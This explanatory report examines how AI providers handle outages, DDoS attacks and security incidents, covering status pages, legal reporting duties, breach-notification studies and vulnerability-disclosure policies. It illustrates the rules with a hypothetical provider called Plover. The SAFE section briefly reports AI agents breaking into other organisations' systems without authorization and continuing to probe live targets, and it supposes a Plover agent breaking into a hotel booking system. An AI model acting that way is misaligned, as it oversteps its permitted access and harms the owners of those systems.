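One row alone is rarely enough to tell whether there was an attack. Retries after a fault can look like a flood, and a skilled attacker will vary the requests. But if thousands of new accounts send near-identical prompts and service recovers when engineers block them, Plover can reasonably call it an attack without knowing who was responsible.

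### ChatGPT in November 2023

OpenAI first publicly described the best-documented attack on an AI service as an unexplained fault. The times below come from its *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023).

| Pacific time | What OpenAI posted | Time since the first post |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November, 12:03 | It is investigating | 0 |
| 12:41 | It has put a fix in place | 38 minutes |
| 17:23 | The outages are continuing | 5 hours 20 minutes |
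| 19:49 | The traffic pattern suggests a DDoS attack | 7 hours 46 minutes |
| 9 November, 13:21 | The incident is over | 25 hours 18 minutes |

The trouble may have started well before the first of these posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT and APIs affected by ‘periodic outages’ after DDoS attack* (2023) dates the first technical problems to about 24 hours before OpenAI mentioned an attack. That week Sam Altman had attributed the outages to interest in new services "far outpacing our expectations". He may have been partly right, since a service already full of new users is easier to overwhelm.

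OpenAI chose its words carefully, describing "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack" without guessing who was responsible. Kelly reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack* that the company also told CNN no user information had been compromised. Customers needed to know that, because "attack" could otherwise have suggested a break-in.

A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed on Telegram that it had caused the ChatGPT outage. It accused OpenAI of bias towards Israel and said it had used a botnet named SkyNet, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI Scrambles To Fix ChatGPT Outage*. Such a claim is weak evidence by itself, since anybody can take credit for an outage already in the news.

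Stronger evidence came 11 months later, in October 2024, when US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed and Alaa Omer, with running the group. CBS News reported that ChatGPT was on the prosecutors' list of targets. The brothers had been in custody since March, and the authorities had seized the group's attack tool. Axios' *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* (2024) reports that the group carried out more than 35,000 attacks in a year.

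The indictment, though only an accusation, changed the common view of the group. The Stack had called the group Russian in 2023, and others suspected it was a front for a government. CrowdStrike, a security company, considers the indictment strong evidence against a government front. If OpenAI had named a culprit in its first day of updates, it might well have named the wrong one.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

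On 27 January 2025, as its chatbot reached the top of Apple's US download chart, DeepSeek announced that it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks". It didn't specify what kind. A reader couldn't tell whether somebody was flooding the service or stealing data from it. (The open database that Wiz found that month was a separate problem.)

Chinese security companies supplied the missing measurements. NSFOCUS recorded three waves of attacks on DeepSeek's API between 25 and 27 January, lasting 35 minutes on average and consisting mainly of reflection attacks. XLab, a research team at the security company QiAnXin, saw two botnets join the attacks on 30 January, when the number of attack commands rose more than a hundredfold.

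The attacks on DeepSeek were real, but they probably weren't the only reason it limited new accounts. The floods of traffic lasted about half an hour, which explains short outages better than it explains the limit. The limit would also have helped DeepSeek cope with a rush of genuine new users. DeepSeek could have settled the question by publishing how much of its traffic came from the attackers and how much from users.

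### Three outages on 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September 2026. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) described outages as common but a simultaneous failure of all three as unusual. The table combines times from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, develops Grok.

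| Company | Trouble began (UTC) | Recovery | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| SpaceXAI | 13:30 | After about three and a half hours for some services | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17, then another period of errors | A routing error, for the first period |

None of the three companies blamed an attack. Users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google hadn't acknowledged any when CircleID published its report that day.

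The SpaceXAI and Anthropic outages may be connected. They began within seven minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Neither company has confirmed a link, and Anthropic's phrase "infrastructure issue" could equally describe a failure in its own systems. OpenAI's problems started more than an hour later and had their own specific cause, so their timing looks more like a coincidence.

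A business that had arranged to switch from Claude to Grok in an emergency would have found both unavailable. It needs to know whether the two services failed for the same reason, because if they did, Grok is a much weaker backup than it looks. Anthropic could answer that by saying whether the fault was at a supplier, even if a contract prevented it from naming the supplier.

### Whether anyone attacked an AI service in 2026

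No major AI provider appears to have publicly confirmed a DDoS attack on its service in 2026, though such attacks continued elsewhere. *Bluesky Hit by Second Major DDoS Attack in Months* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that an attack in August disrupted the social network for hours and that a group claimed responsibility. AI companies may have fended off attacks without any outage, or suffered outages from attacks without disclosing the cause.

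Customers deserve more than a one-line cause for an outage, as Andriani (2026) argues in *If it looks like a DDoS attack*, but a missing explanation isn't evidence of an attack. Andriani distrusted the innocent official explanations for outages at Microsoft, the US aviation authority and a large bank in November 2026. Andriani is an executive at MazeBolt, which sells DDoS defence testing and so benefits when companies fear attacks. The companies and the government had found no evidence of a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press (November 2026) in "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...".

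Four accounts that OpenAI published between March and July 2026 all describe failures with causes other than attacks. Two of them cover the failures of 2 June and 23 July. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 4 March to a scheduling system that ran a large batch of queued actions at once. A faulty configuration update caused another on 25 July. These accounts show that a large AI service can fail repeatedly without being attacked, but they don't show that attacks are rare, because companies may be more willing to write about their mistakes than about attacks.

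### What outage counts can't show

Ookla, which owns the outage tracker Downdetector, counted the days when US users reported far more problems than usual with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the four services together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two.

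The counts don't show causes, because users report what they see. They are also a poor way to compare services. A day counts if a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports, and Ookla calculated that median over the period from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Claude received almost no reports until July 2025, which lowered its median and made the threshold easier to reach once it had more users. ChatGPT had only two such days in early 2026, but it had four of the five days with the most reports in the data, including 2 December 2025, with about 68,000.

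Smaller trackers can be even harder to interpret. International Business Times' *DeepSeek Down?* (2026) cites one that recorded about 67 minutes of disruption for DeepSeek in 30 days, but a longest single incident of about three hours. The tracker may give less weight to partial outages, but a customer would have to guess.

### What status pages record

A status page is a provider's public log of disruptions. It usually lists the affected services and a few short updates, from "investigating" to "resolved", and the first update often arrives late.

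| Incident | Trouble began (UTC) | First post (UTC) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 September 2025 | 06:25 | 06:44 | 19 minutes |
| OpenAI, 23 July 2026 | 14:44 | 15:36 | 52 minutes |
| OpenAI, 20 August 2026 | 23:57 (first user reports) | 00:36 | 39 minutes |
| Anthropic, 3 September 2026 | 13:23 | 13:26 | 3 minutes |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.0* (2025). That incident lasted only 25 minutes, so the status page showed nothing for most of it. BTW Media recorded when OpenAI opened its entry in July. For August, Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* gives a delay of 39 minutes, but by its count user reports had stopped after 24 minutes. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) copies Anthropic's posts from 3 September, when the company posted much faster.

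A provider that publishes its first post quickly may still not explain the incident. At 13:41 that day Anthropic announced that it had identified the cause, but the post didn't name it. When a provider doesn't give the cause, other sites may publish automated guesses. An AI-generated summary on IsDown's page, for example, attributes the errors to a lack of server capacity, which Anthropic's posts don't mention.

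Providers sometimes never publish the cause of an incident. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) covers almost two and a half hours on 25 February and ends with "This incident has been resolved," without giving a cause. A month later, in *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), Anthropic did attribute the errors to a degraded network, about 50 minutes after marking the incident resolved. OpenAI's *Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex* (2026) opens and closes within two minutes and gives no cause. When Schenck (2026) reported on the disruption of 1 December 2026 in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening*, OpenAI had put a fix in place but had not given a cause. These incidents are too few to show how often providers omit the cause, but they do show that customers can't count on an explanation.

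The more detailed outage reports are good. For the outage of 25 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the two periods of disruption and the faulty update behind them. Engineers had undone the update, but a second bug let an automatic system install it again. OpenAI also listed what it would change. But it wrote only that "some users" had errors, without giving a number or percentage, and didn't say when it first noticed the problem.

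Severity labels also deserve some suspicion. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) records a disruption of nearly two hours on 3 September as "Minor", while Outage.Report called that day's trouble a "Major outage". Customers would learn more from the percentage of requests that failed than from either label.

### When the law requires a report

Losing access to personal data can be a data breach under the GDPR, and the European Data Protection Board mentions denial-of-service attacks as one cause. Whether a company must report the breach depends on the risk to people. In the Board's examples, a hospital that can't open patients' records has to report even a temporary loss, while a media company that can't send its newsletter for several hours probably doesn't. A company has to keep an internal record whether or not it reports the breach.

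Most chatbot outages resemble the newsletter case. However, if a clinic stores patients' notes in Plover's service, a two-hour outage could delay treatment. As the controller, the clinic has to judge that risk, so Plover must tell it promptly instead of deciding for itself that the outage was harmless.

An EU regulation of October 2024 sets numerical thresholds under NIS2 for significant incidents at cloud services, which probably include Plover's API. Planned maintenance is excluded. An outage is significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is smaller. A direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower, is enough by itself to make an incident significant.

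If Plover has 400,000 users in the EU, 5% of them is 20,000.

| Outage at Plover | Significant under NIS2? |
|---|---|
| Completely unavailable for 25 minutes | No, unless the loss is large enough |
| Completely unavailable for 45 minutes | Yes |
| Errors for 30,000 EU users for 50 minutes | No, unless the loss is large enough |
| Errors for 30,000 EU users for two hours | Yes |

These thresholds apply whatever the cause. An outage that meets them requires a warning within 24 hours, whether it came from a botnet or a bad software update, and Plover can mark the cause as suspected. This is sensible because a provider can measure how long an outage has lasted well before it can prove who or what caused it.

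In India, the cause of an outage matters because CERT-In lists denial-of-service attacks among the events that companies must report within six hours. A company that delays calling an outage an attack may therefore delay its report.

### What contracts promise

Service contracts mostly promise a percentage of uptime. In 2025 OpenAI advertised 99.9% for its Scale Tier, a plan for large API customers, and Anthropic gave 99.5% as a target for its Priority Tier. In a 30-day month, 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime and 99.5% allows 3 hours 36 minutes. The usual remedy for missing a promised percentage is a credit on the customer's bill. If an outage takes down a travel agency's chatbot, the credit compensates the agency for the service it couldn't use but not for the bookings it lost, and it doesn't include an explanation of what happened.

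Customers can't easily check these percentages on a status page. OpenAI warns that its published figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, so a single customer's experience may differ. The agency should keep its own log of failed requests.

Many service contracts also excuse failures outside the provider's reasonable control. A provider could argue that a DDoS attack qualifies but that an overload after its own product launch doesn't. That gives it a financial reason to call an ambiguous outage an attack. Under a better contract, the provider would pay the same credit whatever the cause, or at least have to show its evidence before refusing to pay.

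### Naming an attack without helping the attacker

The main argument for silence is that attackers want confirmation. Anonymous Sudan both launched and sold attacks, and Amazon reports that groups like it sometimes offer refunds when an attack doesn't have the desired result. A provider that confirms a successful attack gives the seller proof to show its customers. The brothers also allegedly demanded money from some victims to stop attacking, according to Krebs on Security (2024), and public confirmation could make the next threat more convincing.

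An attacker can find out whether a chatbot is down by opening it, and can see on Downdetector how many people are complaining. A provider that confirms the attack therefore tells the attacker fairly little. The confirmation is much more useful to customers, who may switch to a backup because the attack could resume, and who want to know whether their data is safe.

Technical details could help an attacker plan a better attack, such as the volume of traffic that broke the service, the kind of prompt that used the most computing, or the filter that worked. Plover should withhold these until it has fixed the weakness, and it may never need to publish exact limits. It also shouldn't name a group as the attacker during the attack, because that gives the group publicity and may be wrong.

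In its first post, within ten minutes of confirming the problem, Plover could therefore say only that the chatbot is failing for some users and that engineers don't yet know why. Once engineers match the traffic to suspicious accounts, the next post could read: "We suspect a denial-of-service attack. We have found no sign that anyone accessed customer data, and we are still checking." Plover should email business customers the same message, because few of them watch a status page all day.

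The word "suspect" makes clear that Plover could be mistaken. If it later finds from its logs that a faulty update had made customers' apps resend their requests, it should correct the original entry and email everyone who received the first message.

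## When should findings be published, and when kept private?

Plover can confirm a denial-of-service attack while withholding details that would help somebody repeat it. After a break-in, it should similarly separate what it tells the public from what it shares privately. The user who typed her passport number into the travel agency's site should hear quickly that a thief may have it, but she doesn't need the log entries that show how the thief got in. Another company that sends data to the same analytics firm needs those entries immediately, but Plover should send them privately because the thief could read them if they were published.

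### Who needs to know what

| Audience | What it needs | When | What the provider can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Which of their data the thief has, and what they can do about it | As soon as they can do something useful, often the same day | How the intruder got in |
| Regulators and police | Times, scale, the company's response, the evidence so far | Within the legal deadline, with updates | Very little, if they keep the report confidential |
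| Other companies | The intruder's methods and internet addresses, and any faulty product they share | Within hours, if the intruder could use the same route against them | Victims' names and data |
| The public | Cause, timeline, number of people affected, fixes | A short statement early, the full account after the repair | Personal data, and anything that would help repeat the attack |

A company that decides not to publish still has to consider the other three audiences, and it may need a public statement to reach affected people it can't identify.

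Security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to mark how widely recipients may share a message. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the labels. The current version dates from 2022.

| Label | Who may see the message | Example at Plover |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | A suspicion that an employee of the analytics firm sold the password |
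| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Access logs that Plover sends to the travel agency |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A warning that the agency can forward to the companies whose trips it books |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | The intruder's internet addresses, for other AI companies |
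| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The final post-incident report |

The labels are not legally binding unless a contract makes them so. Without one, a recipient who ignores a label mostly risks not getting the next warning. The labels also don't expire, so a message marked AMBER in March is still AMBER years later unless the sender changes it. Plover could add a date, such as "AMBER until 1 June, then CLEAR", so that information doesn't stay restricted just because nobody remembered to change the label.

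### Do notices protect the people who get them?

People who hear about a breach can freeze their credit, close an account or replace a key. Researchers could test how much this helps because American states passed their breach notification laws at different times.

In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) found that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They counted victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, in each state for every six months from 2002 to 2009, by which time 45 states had such a law. They compared states before and after adoption, allowing for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes over time.

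An early version of the study, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%, according to Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The effect on all identity theft may also be smaller than 6.1%. Breaches at companies caused at most 35% of the thefts with a known cause, so a 6.1% cut in thefts caused by breaches would reduce the total by about 2%. However, Romanosky and colleagues also describe their result in one place as a fall in identity theft generally.

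Complaints are also an imperfect measure. A notice may prompt someone to check her bank statements, find a fraud and report it, so a law that helps her can also raise the number of complaints. The true benefit could therefore be larger than these figures.

The effect of a breach notification law seems to depend on what it requires. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path beforehand. Laws that made companies notify regulators cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, but laws that covered low-risk breaches raised them by 4%. These results give some support to both sides of the argument over the EU's proposed changes. The first is a reason to keep regulators informed, while the second favours fewer notices about low-risk breaches.

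Bisogni and Asghari (2020) studied the years 2005 to 2017 and again found only a slight reduction. Fred Cate, a law professor whom Romanosky and colleagues quote, objected more broadly that a notice is too little if breaches do real harm and an unnecessary cost if they don't.

Cate's objection is weaker for AI services, at least when the thief has taken an API key, because the owner can make the key worthless by cancelling it within minutes. A stolen conversation about an illness can't be cancelled, so a notice mainly helps the user to recognise blackmail or a fake email. The studies measured identity theft, so they can't show how much either kind of notice helps, but the benefit for stolen keys is probably much greater than 6%.

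### Does publicity make companies more secure?

Lawmakers also hoped that companies would spend more on security to avoid the embarrassment of a public breach. That depends on customers leaving companies that have been breached. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied whether customers left Home Depot, an American home improvement chain, after a breach in 2014. Thieves had used a supplier's stolen login to enter its network and take 56 million card numbers. Home Depot apparently learned of the theft when the journalist Brian Krebs reported it.

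The researchers had 20 weeks of debit card sales at 302 stores, from one large bank. Every store belonged to the breached company, so they couldn't compare its sales with those of other companies. Instead, they compared 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't, reasoning that angry customers would leave only if they had somewhere else to go. If the news had driven customers away, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's, but the researchers found no sign of this.

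The paper concludes that the laws may be ineffective, but its figures can't support that conclusion. Sales could have fallen by about 16% and still been within the margin of error. The estimate for visits is more precise, but a fall of about 5% would still fit the data. The comparison would also miss customers who bought less at every store. And a company might improve its security because it fears something other than lost sales. Home Depot itself warned investors about the costs of liability, lawsuits and repairs, and didn't mention losing customers.

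Romanosky and colleagues review one study that found share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach and soon recovered, and another that suggested companies invested in security after disclosure laws passed. It is hard to show that companies then suffered fewer break-ins, because a new law makes them report breaches they would previously have hidden, which raises the number of reported breaches.

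Business customers may be less forgiving than retail shoppers. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel after Mixpanel's breach, and Notion disconnected from Fireworks. But both customers heard directly from their supplier, so these cases are better evidence for prompt private notices than for publication.

### What others can learn and check

Publication also helps people who weren't affected. Bisogni and Asghari found that security specialists learn from the breach notices that state attorneys general publish. When OpenAI traced the March 2023 ChatGPT exposure to a fault in redis-py, other users of that software needed to know. In its July 2026 account, Hugging Face warned other companies about the intruding agents while their owner was still unknown.

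Outsiders can also catch a company's mistakes. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of vulnerabilities that its models have found in other people's software. While a flaw is secret, the ledger shows only a hash of its details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that they haven't changed.

About three weeks after the ledger appeared, the security company VulnCheck found that ten flaws listed in it had passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline without being published. VulnCheck could tell only because Anthropic had published the dates. In November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was holding overdue reports on serious flaws and gave the software's maintainers 30 more days.

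Plover could use this method for incidents. On the first day it could publish a hash of its private timeline, and a regulator or auditor could later check that the final report matched what Plover knew at the time. Plover would have to add some random characters to the timeline before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short text and test the guess against the hash. The hash would reveal any later edits, though it can't show that Plover wrote the timeline honestly.

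### Reasons to hold findings back

The best reason to keep a finding private is that the weakness is still open. If Plover explained how the intruder got in before it had suspended the analytics firm's account, readers could follow the same route. But secrecy now protects a company for less time than it used to. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) writes for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. She reports that AI has made it more likely that several people, including criminals, will find the same flaw. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Keeping a known flaw secret therefore gives a company some time to fix it, but a company that uses that time for anything else puts its customers' data at risk.

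Findings can usually be published once the provider has repaired its own server, because attackers can no longer exploit the weakness there. If other companies share the weakness, they should get a private warning before publication.

Police may ask a provider to keep an incident private so that a suspect doesn't destroy evidence or flee. American breach laws generally allow a delay for this reason, and the US attorney general can postpone a listed company's public filing if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A company that never called the police can't justify a delay this way. A provider should get any police request for delay in writing, with an end date.

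Privacy limits what a report should contain, but it is rarely a reason not to write one. Plover can say that the transcripts included passport numbers without printing an extract, and it needn't name a small business if doing so might lead to its customers receiving fake invoices.

Early statements are sometimes wrong. OpenAI corrected its first account of the Mixpanel breach after 23 days. Waiting until then to publish would have avoided the error but left everyone without a warning in the meantime. It is better to publish early and leave the old wording visible beside any correction.

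The last reason to keep findings private is liability. A detailed timeline can help people who sue the company, so its lawyers will want it kept short. The risk to the company is real, but unlike the other reasons for withholding details, this one protects no one else. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by stopping plaintiffs from using a prompt, honest report as an admission of fault. Without such a rule, a company that publishes a frank account takes a legal risk that competitors avoid by saying less.

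### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times revealed this on 4 July 2024, in a report that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The report relies on two anonymous sources, who said the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

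Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the theft a threat to national security. They didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

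Some employees worried that if one person could get in, so could China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, wrote to the board that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said his concerns hadn't led to the dismissal. It also disagreed with his description of its security, including this incident, which it said it had dealt with before he joined. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists.

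OpenAI's first reason is fairly good. Customers had nothing to replace or cancel, and probably no law required a public statement. OpenAI followed much the same rule in March 2023, when it published a detailed account of the ChatGPT exposure because that incident did affect customers.

The second reason is much weaker. OpenAI could easily have been wrong about who the hacker was, and a private thief can sell what he steals to a government. The FBI was better placed to investigate both possibilities, and OpenAI could have told it without telling the public. A confidential warning could also have helped other AI companies, since someone who wanted OpenAI's designs might have wanted theirs. Nothing in the Times report suggests that OpenAI gave them one.

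OpenAI could also have published a short account after the repair with little harm to itself, describing the break-in without repeating any of the stolen designs. Instead the story came out about 15 months later from anonymous sources, alongside the complaints of a man the company had fired. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes OpenAI's response that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". That statement doesn't explain how the hacker got in, how long he stayed or how OpenAI knew that he had gone no further. There is no public evidence that the silence hurt anyone, but outsiders have very little evidence about the incident.

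The laws passed since then might not change the outcome. Design discussions are neither personal data nor model weights, so the three state AI laws wouldn't apply. The EU's Code might apply, but only if a regulator treated the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a private channel for sharing some of the information that OpenAI kept to itself. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would collect confidential reports of incidents involving AI agents, look for recurring failures, and publish advice on preventing them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the proposal's drafters. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 member organisations by then, according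 to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*.

Members would have to report any case in which an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without authorization, or breached confidential information. They would also have to report some near misses, and any agent that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would still have to report an incident if its model had treated the real system as a simulation. This test is far simpler than the one in the state AI laws.

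Suppose Plover discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its agents has broken into a hotel chain's booking system. The dates below assume that every time limit runs from discovery.

| Step | Limit in the draft | Plover's date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the organisations affected | As soon as possible | 1 March, or soon after |
| Tell customers about a "credible" exposure of data | 72 hours | 4 March |
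| Send SAFE a confidential first report | 4 business days | 5 March |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days | 31 March |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 30 May |

Plover would also have to preserve the prompts, the record of what the agent did, the tools it used, and its permissions and credentials. The word "credible" is useful because customers wouldn't have to wait for proof, as Notion's customers had to after the Fireworks breach. But SAFE probably wouldn't cover the theft of Plover's 40,000 transcripts, because the thief was a person with a stolen password.

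The draft makes the public report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. This is a large exception, because a company's lawyers can find a legal constraint on almost any report. It would be easier to accept if a company using it had to announce on day 30 that it was withholding a report, give the general reason and set a date to reconsider.

SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and others send NASA confidential accounts of close calls, and NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. One reason pilots take part is that the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. Axios notes that SAFE, by contrast, offers no formal protection to companies that disclose damaging facts. Julien Soriano of Nvidia, which helped to write the draft, said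 that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But enthusiasm at a conference is weak evidence that members will describe incidents that could get them sued.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance, as Cybersecurity Dive points out, although break-ins by their agents were part of the reason for the proposal. They share information through the Frontier Model Forum instead, which Hugging Face isn't part of. So after the July attack on Hugging Face, the victim and the company whose agents did it would have reported to different groups. *What Is SAFE?*, a guide from the security company Secure.com, says Google isn't a member either and argues that the exchange's value depends on who joins.

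The alliance had not adopted SAFE by early September 2026, and its website still listed the draft as a current request for comments. According to Secure.com's guide, SAFE had no launch date and no way to file a report.

### Deadlines for other people's software

AI companies now find many vulnerabilities in software that others maintain, and they have had to decide how long to keep those secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen nearly opposite policies. The table compares their rules with Project Zero's, based on OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, and Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The earlier Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026).

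| | OpenAI | Anthropic, for reports before 2027 | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | No deadline | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 |
| If attackers are using the flaw | May publish | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| If the maintainer doesn't answer | May publish | Contacts an outside coordinator after 30 days | Contacts one after 15 days | Publishes at the deadline |
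| Wait between patch and full details | Not set | 45 days | 30 days | None; the original date stands |

OpenAI and Anthropic both start from the fact that AI finds more flaws than people did. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI reasoned that its models would find more complex bugs, which maintainers would need longer to fix properly. It left its disclosure timing open-ended and called this "developer-friendly". In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic stressed that other people's models will find the same bugs. It no longer believes that a flaw can stay private for months, as it could when a 90-day wait made sense.

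On serious flaws, Anthropic has the better argument, partly because its experience is more recent. It reports that the same flaws are being rediscovered more often as models improve, while OpenAI wrote its explanation in June 2025. But a deadline doesn't ensure that a flaw gets fixed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old, but if maintainers keep fixing flaws at that rate, shorter deadlines will reveal many unpatched flaws to attackers.

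Volunteers do much of this work. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message in which the maintainer Jeremy Stanley described "a seemingly unending deluge of vulnerability reports" from researchers using AI. Anthropic tries to limit the burden by including a suggested patch where it can, agreeing on a pace before it sends a large batch of reports, and allowing 14 more days when a maintainer is making progress. It will also negotiate over software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software.

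Software companies also warned Project Zero that if one finder's deadline is much shorter than everyone else's, a company may fix that finder's bugs before more dangerous ones, or decide it can't meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening its deadline in steps over more than a year, whereas Anthropic will go from 90 days to 30 in a single step.

Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about when to publish the full technical details of a patched flaw. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after the patch so that users have time to install it. Project Zero has dropped a similar wait because it thinks that attackers can work out the flaw from the patch anyway and that the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. If Project Zero is right about attackers, Anthropic's wait mainly keeps the details from defenders, who have less time to study every patch.

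### Whether the companies meet their own standards

OpenAI sets no deadline for repairs, either to other companies' software or to its own. It may publish a flaw in someone else's software without consent if the owner "has not acted with appropriate diligence", but its policy does not give researchers the same right when they find a flaw in OpenAI's systems.

Anthropic's shorter deadlines don't apply to its own systems. A separate document, its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, covers flaws that outsiders find there. The company also publishes much less about its own flaws than about other people's. Its ledger has a separate entry for each flaw it finds in other people's systems, with a severity rating once it has sent the report. For Anthropic's internal systems, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports only a total.

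Some of this difference is reasonable, since users can't patch Anthropic's servers and an itemised list might show intruders how the company's network is laid out. But Anthropic could still publish how many of the 18,000 flaws were serious, how many days it typically took to fix them, and whether anyone had exploited them before they were fixed. The repair times would show whether it meets the 30-day limit it sets for volunteers.

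Anthropic's handling of the Cathedral intrusion is not encouraging. When attackers are already using a flaw in someone else's software, Anthropic aims to disclose it publicly after seven days, but its own business customers waited 28 days to hear about Cathedral. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had already shut Cathedral out, while a flaw that attackers are using usually stays open until someone patches it.
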